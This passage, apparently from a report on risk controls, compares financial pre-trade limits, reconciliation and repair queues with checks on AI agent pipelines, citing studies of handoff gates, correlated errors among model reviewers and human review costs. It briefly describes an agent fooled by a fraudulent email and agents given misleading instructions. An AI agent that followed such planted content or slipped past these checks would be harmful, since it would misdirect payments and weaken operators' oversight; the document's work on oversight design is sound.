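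Merrill periodically reviewed its controls. The reviewers confirmed that each control worked as designed, but did not ask whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful. Several exchanges also fined the firm. According to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch 3 Million*, they found that some desks had set high size and value limits without other controls to back them up, and that some had no price test when the rule took effect.

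A limit can also be set too low. Suppose a desk sends 10,000 orders a day, one of which is a mistake. If a soft block catches the mistake but also stops 1% of the good orders, traders see about 100 false warnings for each real one and will probably start clicking through them, as Citigroup's did. If the desk raises the threshold until only 0.01% of good orders trigger it, traders see about one false warning a day and have a reason to read the warnings, but some smaller errors will get through. Traders can't override a hard block when it is wrong, so the desk can set it higher still, at a size that none of its customers would plausibly want.

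The right thresholds also change as customers and markets do. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold, how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure, and how the broker monitors whether it is still suitable. Many brokers apparently still can't show this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, publishes its examiners' findings each year. In the 2025 findings, as summarised in Global Relay's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report*, some brokers had set no order limits or capital thresholds, and some relied too heavily on outside vendors. In the next year's findings, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some brokers had set unreasonable thresholds or had not documented why their thresholds were reasonable. Neither summary gives the number of brokers involved,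 but the complaints closely resemble those against Merrill a decade earlier.

### How Goldman Sachs staff lifted the blocks

A control at Goldman Sachs detected an error, but an employee switched it off. On 20 August 2013 the firm was using new software to match customers' options orders with its own. Goldman's orders were contingent, meaning they were supposed to wait inside its systems until a suitable customer order arrived. A configuration error turned them into live orders and gave each one a price of $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

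Two controls could have contained the damage. Goldman's price test allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during the day. A wider range may have been sensible because there was little trading to compare prices with, but the SEC concluded that daytime limits would have stopped thousands of the orders. The other control automatically blocked outgoing messages when their rate became too high. Goldman called these blocks circuit breakers, although they stopped only its own orders. They worked, but staff lifted them repeatedly before the open and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee responsible believed he had the authority, and that no one objected.

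About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman could have lost $500 million. It lost only about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, which few other businesses could expect from a counterparty after a mistake on this scale.

The employee's reaction is understandable, because a busy market can trigger a block on the message rate, and from a control desk a burst of good orders may look much like a burst of bad ones. Under Article 15 of RTS 6, a firm may send a blocked order only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after its risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This is slower than lifting the block for all orders, but it makes someone look at the order. According to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance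 Risks*, US brokers should also document any changes they make to their limits during the day.

The SEC also found a weakness at Goldman that was unrelated to that morning. The firm updated its calculation of how much of its capital threshold it had used only every 30 minutes, and it had no automatic way to stop orders if it went over. At the average rate at which Knight built up positions during its failure, a broker could add about $4.4 billion of positions between two calculations. Goldman had also left several business units out of the total for months, so even an up-to-date figure would have been too low.

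Some controls fail even though nobody has changed them. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, found that Goldman had a control to suspend disruptive trading when prices became too volatile, but it malfunctioned on 29 December 2017 while a customer was placing a large order near the close. A firm can look for such faults by regularly sending deliberately bad orders through a test copy of its systems and checking that each limit stops them.

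### What the checks cost in speed

Traders who valued unfiltered access for its speed had reason to dislike the new rule, and several firms warned the SEC that each broker in a chain might have to repeat the same tests. The SEC exempted brokers that only pass orders between exchanges from most of the requirements, since those orders have just gone through another broker's controls. These brokers must still test for erroneous and duplicate orders.

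Public measurements of the delay are scarce. The closest comparison comes from Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services created for rules about who may access what. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) cites tests in which checking a request against a mathematical model of Cedar's rules took an average of 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). A delay of that size would matter to high-frequency traders, who typically react in under 100 microseconds, but it would make no practical difference to an AI agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading agent, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. Checking a real spending limit would also require looking up a running total, perhaps on another computer, but even a delay of a tenth of a second would be trivial compared with the time the agent takes to decide.

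The larger drawback is likely to be that the limits block good actions. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena capped each agent's position at the 300 shares it started with and froze all the agents' orders after sharp price falls. In a calm hour, agents based on one of Google's Gemini models traded 4.1% of their holdings with these controls and 9.8% without them. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought trading back to 9.8% and changed the deepest price fall under the position and loss limits by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the tighter cap had blocked many purchases while adding almost no safety.

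### The same limits on an agent's tool calls

Most pre-trade controls have a straightforward equivalent for an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Control on orders | Control on payments by an agent |
|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Maximum for one payment |
| Credit threshold, including outstanding orders | Daily budget, including payments not yet complete |
| Message limit | Maximum number of tool calls per minute |
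| Restricted securities | List of allowed recipients |
| Price collar | Maximum difference between the invoice and the purchase order |
| Duplicate test | One payment per invoice number |
| Limit on repeated executions | Suspension after a set number of similar payments, until a person restarts the agent |

A list of allowed recipients may be the most useful of these limits. If a fraudulent email fools an agent, the agent still can't send any amount to the fraudster's account unless that account is on the list. The list protects the company only if the agent can't add to it, which is the SEC's principle of exclusive control applied to software. A person then handles new suppliers and changes of bank details as exceptions. Similar lists can restrict which databases or files an agent may change. Such a list would have helped PocketOS, but a rate limit would not have.

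A separately funded account is an even simpler limit. Robinhood, a US retail broker, lets customers connect an AI agent to an account and restricts the agent to trading with the money in it. If the agent cannot borrow or make trades that could lose more than they cost, the customer's maximum loss is the balance. No one has to calculate a running total, because the agent cannot trade with the rest of the customer's money. According to a legal analysis on LexBlog, the agent can still read the account numbers, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The funding limit does not stop it from leaking that information. Approval before each trade is optional, and Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. The product had more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026.

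Another approach, used by payment companies, is to have the customer sign a mandate that states what the agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, works roughly this way. When the customer is present, they approve a basket that lists the goods, seller and price, and their device signs it cryptographically. If the agent later changes the amount or the seller, the signature no longer matches and the payment company can refuse the payment. For purchases made while the customer is absent, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The signature provides good evidence of what the customer authorised, which a spending cap alone does not. But a mandate to buy running shoes for under $100 would also cover shoes in the wrong size, unless the customer specified the size.

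Financial rules can be much more complicated than a maximum price, and a programmer may make a mistake when coding them. Rashie proposes using Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and an AI model called Aristotle translates it into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, separate software intercepts the tool call and turns it into a mathematical statement that the trade obeys every rule. The trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

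Rashie identifies the translation as the main weak point. A proof shows that the trade obeys the rule in the code, which may differ from the rule the officer intended. Suppose the model translates the 10% limit as a cap on each trade, measured against the morning's capital. An agent could then make ten trades of 9% each and commit 90% of the firm's capital, with a valid proof every time. For a single cap, comparing two numbers gives the same protection and has fewer ways to fail. Formal proof is more likely to be worthwhile when many rules interact.

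Rashie also argues that a second AI model could not serve as the filter under Rule 15c3-5, because a probabilistic system cannot give the broker "exclusive control". Rashie seems to misread the phrase, which concerns who may adjust the controls. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not perfect. An AI filter that sometimes lets an oversized order through would still be a poor substitute for a numeric limit, which costs less to run and makes no such mistakes.

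According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA believes autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting the systems they can reach.

### How many trading agents enforce limits

Researchers who design AI trading agents have mostly left such limits out. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, seven of which had published code. None of the seven enforced a position limit, a maximum loss or a stop-loss (a rule to sell once the price falls to a set level) outside the AI model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a field that the model filled in when writing its report. FinAgent included a stop-loss strategy that the rest of the program never used. The QuantAgent paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contained neither.

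Wang and Saxena had the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit each system's code three times, and its ratings agreed in 56 of 63 cases. They also searched for risk limits with a simple program and settled disagreements by reading the relevant lines, so the finding does not depend only on the model's judgement.

Commercial trading agents may still have limits. None of the seven systems could send an order to a broker, and a prototype that never trades has little need for a spending cap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested on historical data, in simulations or in live markets, and only 47 of the studies specified how trades would be executed. The danger is that someone will connect a prototype to a real account and assume that the code includes the risk controls described in the paper. More than 100,000 users of the software site GitHub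 have bookmarked TradingAgents, so some have probably tried connecting it to a real account. A US broker would still have to apply its own pre-trade controls to the resulting orders, but it would set them to protect itself and the market, so they might not stop a small customer from losing everything in the account.

### Actions that pass every limit

An agent can do harm while staying within all of its limits. A size limit that blocked the pension fund's instruction with the missing zero would also block many correct instructions. The same is true of a limit that blocked a $4,800 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. Limits are based only on what is normal, so to catch either mistake, a company needs to know what should have happened in that particular case.

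Small actions can also add up. Knight's trades averaged only about $1,660 each, so no sensible limit on order size would have stopped them. A limit on the total would have, but Knight's $2 million limit was not linked to the router. An agent with a cap of $10,000 per payment can spend $990,000 in 100 payments of $9,900. A daily budget of $50,000 prevents that, but still allows $12.5 million over 250 working days. Operators therefore need limits over several periods, and across all the agents that can spend the same money. Even these limits don't fully protect other people. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents read a fake headline and sold their shares, which position limits allow. Limits on positions and losses reduced the average maximum price fall from about 9.6% to 3.6%, but the price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of runs. Most of the selling happened before any agent reached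 its loss limit.

A limit's effect also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena's agents stopped trading once they had lost 3%. When the researchers replaced this rule with a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares at the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each forced sale pushed other agents to their own limits.

A limit can fail when the data behind it is wrong or missing. A missing price had disabled Citigroup's warning about the value of its $444 billion basket. Goldman's capital total left out whole business units. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists brokers whose inaccurate books led them to miscalculate their net capital, the minimum cushion that the law requires them to hold. With agents, the most likely form of this mistake is letting the agent supply the figure used to check its own work. If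 an agent misreads an invoice for $1,200 as $12,000 and passes that number to both the payment system and the check, the two amounts will match. The check has to get the amount from a source the agent can't write to, and it should block the payment if the amount is missing. A failed data feed will then hold up good payments as well, but people can release those later.

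## Checking each handoff against an independent record

Financial firms can often check a system against a figure it cannot alter, because another party has recorded the same event. Software compares the two records and reports any difference. This comparison can catch a trade or payment that disagrees with the other party's books even if it looks ordinary, whereas a limit can only stop one that looks unusual. Agent pipelines seldom have a second record, but researchers have begun to test the effect of adding one.

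### Two records of the same trade

The clerk with a fax and a ticket was comparing two records, and several kinds of software now do that job. Matching compares the buyer's and seller's details of a trade, field by field, before settlement. Afterwards, in reconciliation, a firm compares the shares and cash in its own books with its custodian's or clearing house's figures, since someone may still post a correctly matched trade to the wrong account. Firms that send transactions in batches also use control totals. The sender states how many transactions the batch contains and what they add up to, and the recipient recalculates both numbers. A wrong total shows that something is missing or altered but not which item, and two errors that cancel out leave the total unchanged.

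These checks may come hours after the trade, which is too late for a firm that trades by algorithm. Many exchanges therefore provide a drop copy, a second feed of a firm's orders and trades that goes to its risk or operations staff almost immediately. The drop copy counts as an independent source because the exchange produces it. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes how firms compare this feed with the reports their trading systems receive. FIA's *Drop Copy Recommendations* (2013) advised keeping the feed's connections, hardware and software as separate as possible from the trading system's, so that the feed keeps working if the trading connection fails.

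An EU rule, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to reconcile their own logs with information from exchanges, brokers, clearing members and data providers (ESMA, 2017).

### One mismatch, from detection to repair

Suppose the pension fund's order for 50,000 shares has passed its pre-trade controls, and the exchange fills it in three executions. The broker's trading connection fails just before the third report arrives.

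| | Broker's trading system | Drop copy |
|---|---|---|
| First execution | 20,000 at $39.80 | 20,000 at $39.80 |
| Second execution | 22,000 at $39.85 | 22,000 at $39.85 |
| Third execution | Missing | 8,000 at $39.90 |
| Bought so far | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| Still to buy | 8,000 | 0 |
| Cost | $1,672,700 | $1,991,900 |

Software compares the two running totals and finds a difference of 8,000 shares. It waits a few seconds in case the report is only late, because FIA recommends alerting staff when a discrepancy is persistent and unexplained. The broker then suspends the order, because its own system still shows 8,000 shares to buy and could buy them a second time.

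Each execution has its own identifier, so the software can find the one that appears in only one record. Staff ask the exchange to resend the report, add the execution to the trading system and run the comparison again. Both records now show 50,000 shares and a cost of $1,991,900. When the clearing house sends its figures that evening, the broker can check the position and the cash against a third record.

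The comparison works because one fault is unlikely to remove the same execution from both records, and because both records use fields with the same fixed meanings. If the broker's trading system had produced both columns, they would have matched, but both would have been wrong. The comparison also needs a report from the second party. Under ESMA's (2020) draft rules, trade repositories, which are databases of derivatives trades, would reconcile a trade only if both sides had a duty to report it. Even then, if the fund manager had meant to buy 5,000 shares, every record in the table would agree on the wrong quantity.

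The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The router traded an average of about 1.9 million shares for each of the 212 small retail orders, so even a crude check that executions did not exceed the parent order would have detected the fault almost immediately.

Knight's systems made a similar comparison when they put the unmatched executions in the account with the $2 million limit, but the mismatch did not stop the router. The screen showing the growing positions did not raise alerts or display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already.

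### The same check at the end and at every handoff

A boundary gate automatically checks an agent's output before the next agent uses it. Singh and Pawar tested such gates in their pipeline for analysing company accounts. The gate was a simple program, with no AI model, that compared figures in the text with reference values and allowed a difference of 2%. It marked any wrong figure as refuted and passed the next agent an instruction to use the corrected figure.

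The researchers ran their 140 questions and 346 planted errors through agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways.

| | No check | One check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of these errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

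Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The gates clearly helped, but the table makes the effect of timing look larger than it was. The end check could detect errors, but there was no later agent to correct them. The first two columns therefore describe effectively the same pipeline, and the 2.3-point difference in surviving errors is probably due to chance.

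A fairer comparison would be with a final check that sends a bad report back or blocks its release. In Singh and Pawar's earlier experiment, a similar program still caught 67.1% of planted errors in the reviewer's text, so a final check that could return or block reports might have stopped many of the bad ones. The pipeline would still have wasted work on a false figure, and someone would have had to trace that figure back through several agents.

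The gates also had the benchmark's correct answers to check against, which few live pipelines have. A bank can compare a copied figure with its ledger, but to check a new calculation, software would have to repeat it from trusted inputs. Singh and Pawar also planted only large errors, of 5% or more. A gate with a 2% tolerance would let a 1% error through, which on a $2 million trade is $20,000.

However, the three gates together added about 0.9 seconds to a run, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm.

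The lower quality score has more than one cause. The evaluator judged each report's internal consistency without access to the correct figures, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well. Some of the fall reflects a real defect, because in 87 of the 266 interventions the false figure disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report. Some of it may be noise, since the two pipelines without working corrections differed by 0.28 points, more than half of the 0.51-point fall. Software that inserted the correct figure itself would avoid the gaps, much as the broker's staff add the missing execution rather than just report it.

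### Why three gates found little more than one

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar combine these results by multiplying the shares that escaped each gate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The formula predicts the share of errors that no gate flags. That share was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead compares the prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived to the final report, a lower figure because later agents dropped some of the unflagged errors. It attributes the difference between the prediction and 16.2% to numbers that agents had rounded or rewritten in other units.

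The formula fails because it treats the gates as independent. The first gate missed 85 errors. The two later gates caught five of those, whereas independent gates with the same detection rates would have caught about 48. All three gates were copies of the same program with the same reference values, so if the first could not interpret a number, the others probably could not either. Similarly, Citibank's two supervisors both overlooked the same unticked boxes.

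The later gates still seem to have helped, mostly by repeating corrections. After the first gate, 70.2% of the false figures remained in the analyst's text, so the analyst must have ignored many of the corrections. After the second gate, 24.6% remained in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline without gates. Nobody ran the pipeline with the first gate alone, so its share of the final improvement is unknown.

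The third gate's 10.7% is also misleading, because three-quarters of the errors were already gone by the time it ran. It flagged about 37 of the roughly 85 that were left, or a little over 40%. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% as evidence that nearly 90% of errors become unrecoverable once a writer has worked them into a narrative. Errors do become harder to detect along the pipeline, but these figures exaggerate how much. An operator with a limited budget should still put the first gate straight after the agent that extracts the facts. A later check would help more if it used a different source instead of repeating the same gate.

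### Fixed rules and model reviewers

Someone has to write a fixed rule for each kind of handoff, whereas a second AI model can review almost any text without one. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with AI review on identical decisions. In the paper's pipeline, one agent reads a request, such as the terms for a vendor contract, and passes the requirements to two worker agents. A fourth agent merges their proposals. The first agent writes each requirement as an exact quotation from the request and a condition that software can test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Software discards any requirement whose quotation does not appear in the request, then tests the final decision against the rest.

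With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the merging agent's first decision broke a requirement in 61 of the cases used for the comparison. The software caught 78.7% of these violations, and a model reviewer with the same information caught 59.0%. In a set of 28 correct decisions, the reviewer's objection rate was 43 percentage points higher than the software's. All 61 violations came from runs in which the researchers had given an agent misleading instructions, so the rates for ordinary mistakes may differ. A second model produced only four violations, too few for a comparison.

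The remaining errors came from the list of requirements, not from the test. The first agent correctly captured only about 85% of the requirements, and when the researchers supplied a perfect list, no bad decision went ahead. Putting the handoff into a fixed format did little by itself. Without interference, 62.5% of final decisions broke a requirement when the agents passed on plain text, compared with 56.2% when they used a fixed format without a check. With the tested list, the figure fell to 14.6%, but the pipeline refused to decide in 35.4% of cases, and correct decisions rose only from 43.8% to 47.9%.

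The stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, seemed to do worse with the list. Without interference, it broke a requirement in one of 36 cases with the fixed format alone and in four of 36 with a digitally signed version of the list. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but writing the list gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a similar advantage for fixed checks on agents that operate desktop software. The checks agreed with human assessors on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model reviewer did so on 95. Better evidence may explain much of the difference, because the checks inspected the application's state after the agent had finished and the reviewer worked from screenshots. Where answers are unambiguous, a model reviewer can do nearly as well. In *TimeWarp* (2026), which tested agents on web tasks, fixed checks and a model reviewer agreed 99.87% of the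 time, although the researchers had used the reviewer to validate the checks.

*Maat* (2026), a proposal for rule-based checks at handoffs, warns that a badly configured rule will consistently give the wrong verdict. A few test cases should expose the error, whereas a model reviewer may pass a test once and fail the same test later.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The chance that a wrong answer gets past a reviewer is

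P(answer is wrong) × P(reviewer accepts it, given that it is wrong)

If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewer accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, two errors per 1,000 cases get through. If the reviewer shares many of the agent's misconceptions and accepts half of the wrong answers, ten get through. An operator can't tell from the reviewer's overall accuracy which is happening, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how much the two models' errors overlap.

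Different models' errors usually overlap heavily. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that served as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

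A panel of reviewers suffers from the same problem. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if the reviewers always fail together), the panel contains roughly as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models choosing the better of two answers.

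| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people chose, and deliberately included items on which they disagreed.

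Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the three leading models, which were each 91–93% accurate and made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Using models from different suppliers helped little. The average correlation between leading models was 0.42 across suppliers and 0.40 among models from Google alone. Weaker models' errors were more distinct from those of the leading models, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. The three leading models from different suppliers, on their own, did better than this larger group on the first dataset (93.3%) but worse on the second (68.0%).

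Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

A second model can still catch many errors. In Singh and Pawar's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84 planted figures, and Qwen3.5-397B caught 59 of them. Qwen missed 45 figures in total, including the other 25 that DeepSeek missed. If the models' errors were independent, they would be expected to share only about 11 misses. An operator who calculated the benefit of a second model from the two separate error rates would therefore overestimate it.

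### Finding a second record for prose, code and judgements

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* advises giving a reviewer evidence that the first agent did not use. For prose, an operator can start by having an agent keep a provenance record that lists the document, location and exact words behind each figure or factual claim. Software can then open the document and check that it contains those words and that the number matches, as Chen and colleagues' program did with quotations. The software has to fetch the document itself, because a copy supplied by the agent that made the claim is not an independent record.

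If the provenance record travels with the text, an agent at the fourth stage can still check a figure from the first. The record would also have shown that the writer in Singh and Pawar's illustration had no source for the "supply chain disruptions" it added. It is harder to test whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, and an outdated source passes every check because the cited text is there, as the advice was on the wiki page that misled Amazon's engineer.

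Saved handoffs also help after someone finds an error. Barrak could trace errors to a stage automatically only because he had the right answers, but bank staff could work back through similar records once a customer complained.

For code, the second record can be the program's behavior when it runs. Tests are useful if their expected results come from somewhere other than the agent that wrote the code. A bank that replaces an old program can run both versions on the same transactions and investigate every difference, although this will preserve the old program's mistakes.

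It could also commission several programs and compare their results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a missile-launch decision program from a specification that researchers first used with human programmers in the 1980s. Of the 48 programs that passed an initial test, 27 made no errors on a million further inputs. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, and this mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different programming languages.

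Majority voting among three programs nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. One very poor program caused more than half of the failures. Without it, a single program would have failed about 173 times on average, so voting helped mainly because the other programs outvoted that one.

A judgement may have no independent record to check it against when an agent makes it. A forecast, for example, can be checked only once the outcome is known, which is too late to stop the first bad decision. Asking several models in the meantime is a weaker check than it appears, because their errors tend to be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

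Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure both the accuracy of model judges and the mistakes they share. Similarly, an operator could mix cases that experts have already decided into an agent's ordinary work. The operator could then measure the agent's error rate on that kind of case, but could not tell whether the agent was right about any particular new one.

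Some decisions that seem to rest on judgement can be checked against a record, if the operator looks for one. In the case of the missing zero, the second agent infers from the broker's emails that a confirmation for 5,000 shares should have been for 50,000. A gate before the next agent could look up the fund's original order and the exchange's report of what it executed, which FIA wanted brokers to pass on to their clients. The agent is right if the exchange reported 50,000 shares. If it reported 5,000, the confirmation was correct and the rest of the order was never executed, so the agent would be instructing the custodian to pay for 45,000 shares that the fund had not bought. Another model that only reread the emails could make the same mistake.

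## Choosing which cases a person still reviews

When a gate finds that an agent's answer disagrees with the exchange's report, a person still has to work out which is wrong. Financial firms send such cases to a repair queue, where staff correct them and return them to the automated process. O'Reilly's textbook chapter calls this managing by exception. The way a firm sets its automatic tests determines how many cases reach the queue, and a queue that is too long can be as harmful as one that is too short.

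### Tolerances and repair queues

The UK's *Measures to prevent settlement fails* requires a central securities depository, which keeps the official record of who owns each security, to process every settlement instruction automatically. If its staff intervene manually, the depository must tell the regulator why within 30 days, unless it has already reported the same reason. The regulator can then reject the reason and forbid further interventions on that ground.

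Two firms' instructions for the same trade often differ by a few cents because of rounding, and a clerk's time costs more than the difference. The rules therefore allow instructions to match if the amounts differ by up to €2 on trades of up to €100,000, or by up to €25 on larger ones. This tolerance covers only money. The number of shares must agree exactly, so a missing zero there always stops a trade. Clearstream's *Foreign currency matching tolerance amounts valid from 1 February 2026* lists the equivalent limits in other currencies, such as 4 and 44 Australian dollars. Clearstream, a settlement company, updates them each February, or sooner if exchange rates move sharply.

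These tolerances are far tighter than the 2% that Singh and Pawar allowed in their gates between agents. Both settlement amounts come from the same price and quantity, so they should agree almost to the cent, whereas an agent writing prose may reasonably round a figure. An operator can set a tight tolerance for numbers that an agent copies and a looser one for numbers that it summarises. Small differences in the same direction can still add up. Differences of €25 on 10,000 trades could total €250,000 a day, so the software should also keep a running total of the differences it accepts.

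Staff then have to decide which exception to repair first. Suppose a clerk has time to repair only one of three trades before a 9 p.m. cut-off. A $5 million trade is not due until the next day, while a $2 million trade and a $10,000 trade are both due that night. The clerk should repair the $2 million trade, because delaying it would cost the most. Ranking by value alone would put the $5 million trade first, although it can wait, and ranking by deadline alone might put the $10,000 trade first. Deadlines also matter under the UK rules, which require a depository to offer to tell a firm within an hour that its counterparty's instruction has failed to match, or immediately if the attempt came in the last five hours before the cut-off.

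### When the queue overflows

A backlog builds quickly when more cases arrive than staff can clear. If 2% of 10,000 daily cases are exceptions and staff can review 160 a day, the backlog grows by 40 a day and exceeds a full day's work within a week. The operator can hold the extra cases, hire more reviewers, give the agents less work or let some cases through unchecked.

U.S. Bank chose to let some cases through without review, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions. The bank's software ran 22 kinds of test on its transactions and sent the alerts to investigators. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank capped the number of alerts from the six tests that produced the most. As late as 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets but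 only 30 investigators, and an employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on depended increasingly on "staffing levels".

The bank tested whether the caps were too low by having investigators review samples of the alerts just below the cut-off, which nobody would normally have seen. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, on average, half the transactions in the past year's samples had led to a suspicious activity report. If the cut-off had been in the right place, those cases would hardly have been worth reviewing. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012 and kept the caps.

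Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A later review of part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. The bank paid $70 million to the Treasury as part of a wider settlement.

An operator of agents could make the same mistake without noticing, for example by raising the threshold for review whenever reviewers fall behind. For most payments, it is safer to hold the extra cases until someone can review them, since paying a supplier two days late is easier to deal with than paying ten times too much. Holding cases also makes the shortage of reviewers visible to managers. It works less well when delay does harm, as with a trade about to miss its settlement date, so the operator should decide in advance which cases may go through without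 review.

### When a review is worth its cost

A person should review an item if the loss that the review would prevent, on average, is greater than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > c

- p is the probability that the item is wrong.
- d is the probability that the reviewer notices the error and corrects it.
- L is the loss if the error goes through.
- c is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any correct items that the reviewer rejects.

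*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for the agent to apply. The agent should hand a case to a person when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L. This assumes the person is always right. If the reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, the threshold falls to 1 − c/(dL), so a less reliable reviewer should receive fewer cases.

At a hypothetical company, agents process 10,000 supplier invoices a day, and 0.5% of them, or 50, are wrong. Each wrong invoice costs the company $400 on average. A person can review an invoice in three minutes, at a cost of $2, and catches 60% of the errors. An automatic check costs almost nothing to run and catches 75%, but it also flags 1% of the correct invoices. Sorting out each flagged invoice costs $10 in staff time.

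| | Errors left per day | Loss from those errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| A person reviews every invoice | 20 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Automatic check | 12.5 | $5,000 | $1,400 | $6,400 |
| Automatic check, then a person reviews the rest | 5 | $2,000 | $21,100 | $23,100 |

Reviewing every invoice would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff, and would cost more than the errors it prevented. Combining this review with the automatic check leaves the fewest errors, but the review would cost about $19,700 a day to prevent another $3,000 of losses. It would prevent less if reviewers were worse at spotting the errors that the automatic check missed. On these figures, the company should drop the general review and keep the automatic check.

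Now suppose the company also receives five invoices a day for $2 million each, which are wrong just as often, and that it would lose the full amount if it paid a wrong one. They add only one error every 40 days, which hardly changes the number of errors left but greatly increases the average daily loss. With no review, they would cost the company $50,000 a day on average, compared with $20,000 for the other 10,000 invoices together. With the automatic check, they would still cost $12,500 a day.

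A person who spent an hour on each large invoice would cost $200 a day and prevent an average of $7,500 in losses. The review would be worthwhile even if the person caught only 13.6% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. A three-minute review after the automatic check pays for itself on any invoice where the company could lose more than about $2,600.

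The rule gives one loss of $2 million the same weight as 5,000 losses of $400. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company should give that loss more weight. The example assumes that large invoices are wrong as often as small ones, but a fraudster has more reason to forge a large one.

### Whether an agent knows when to ask

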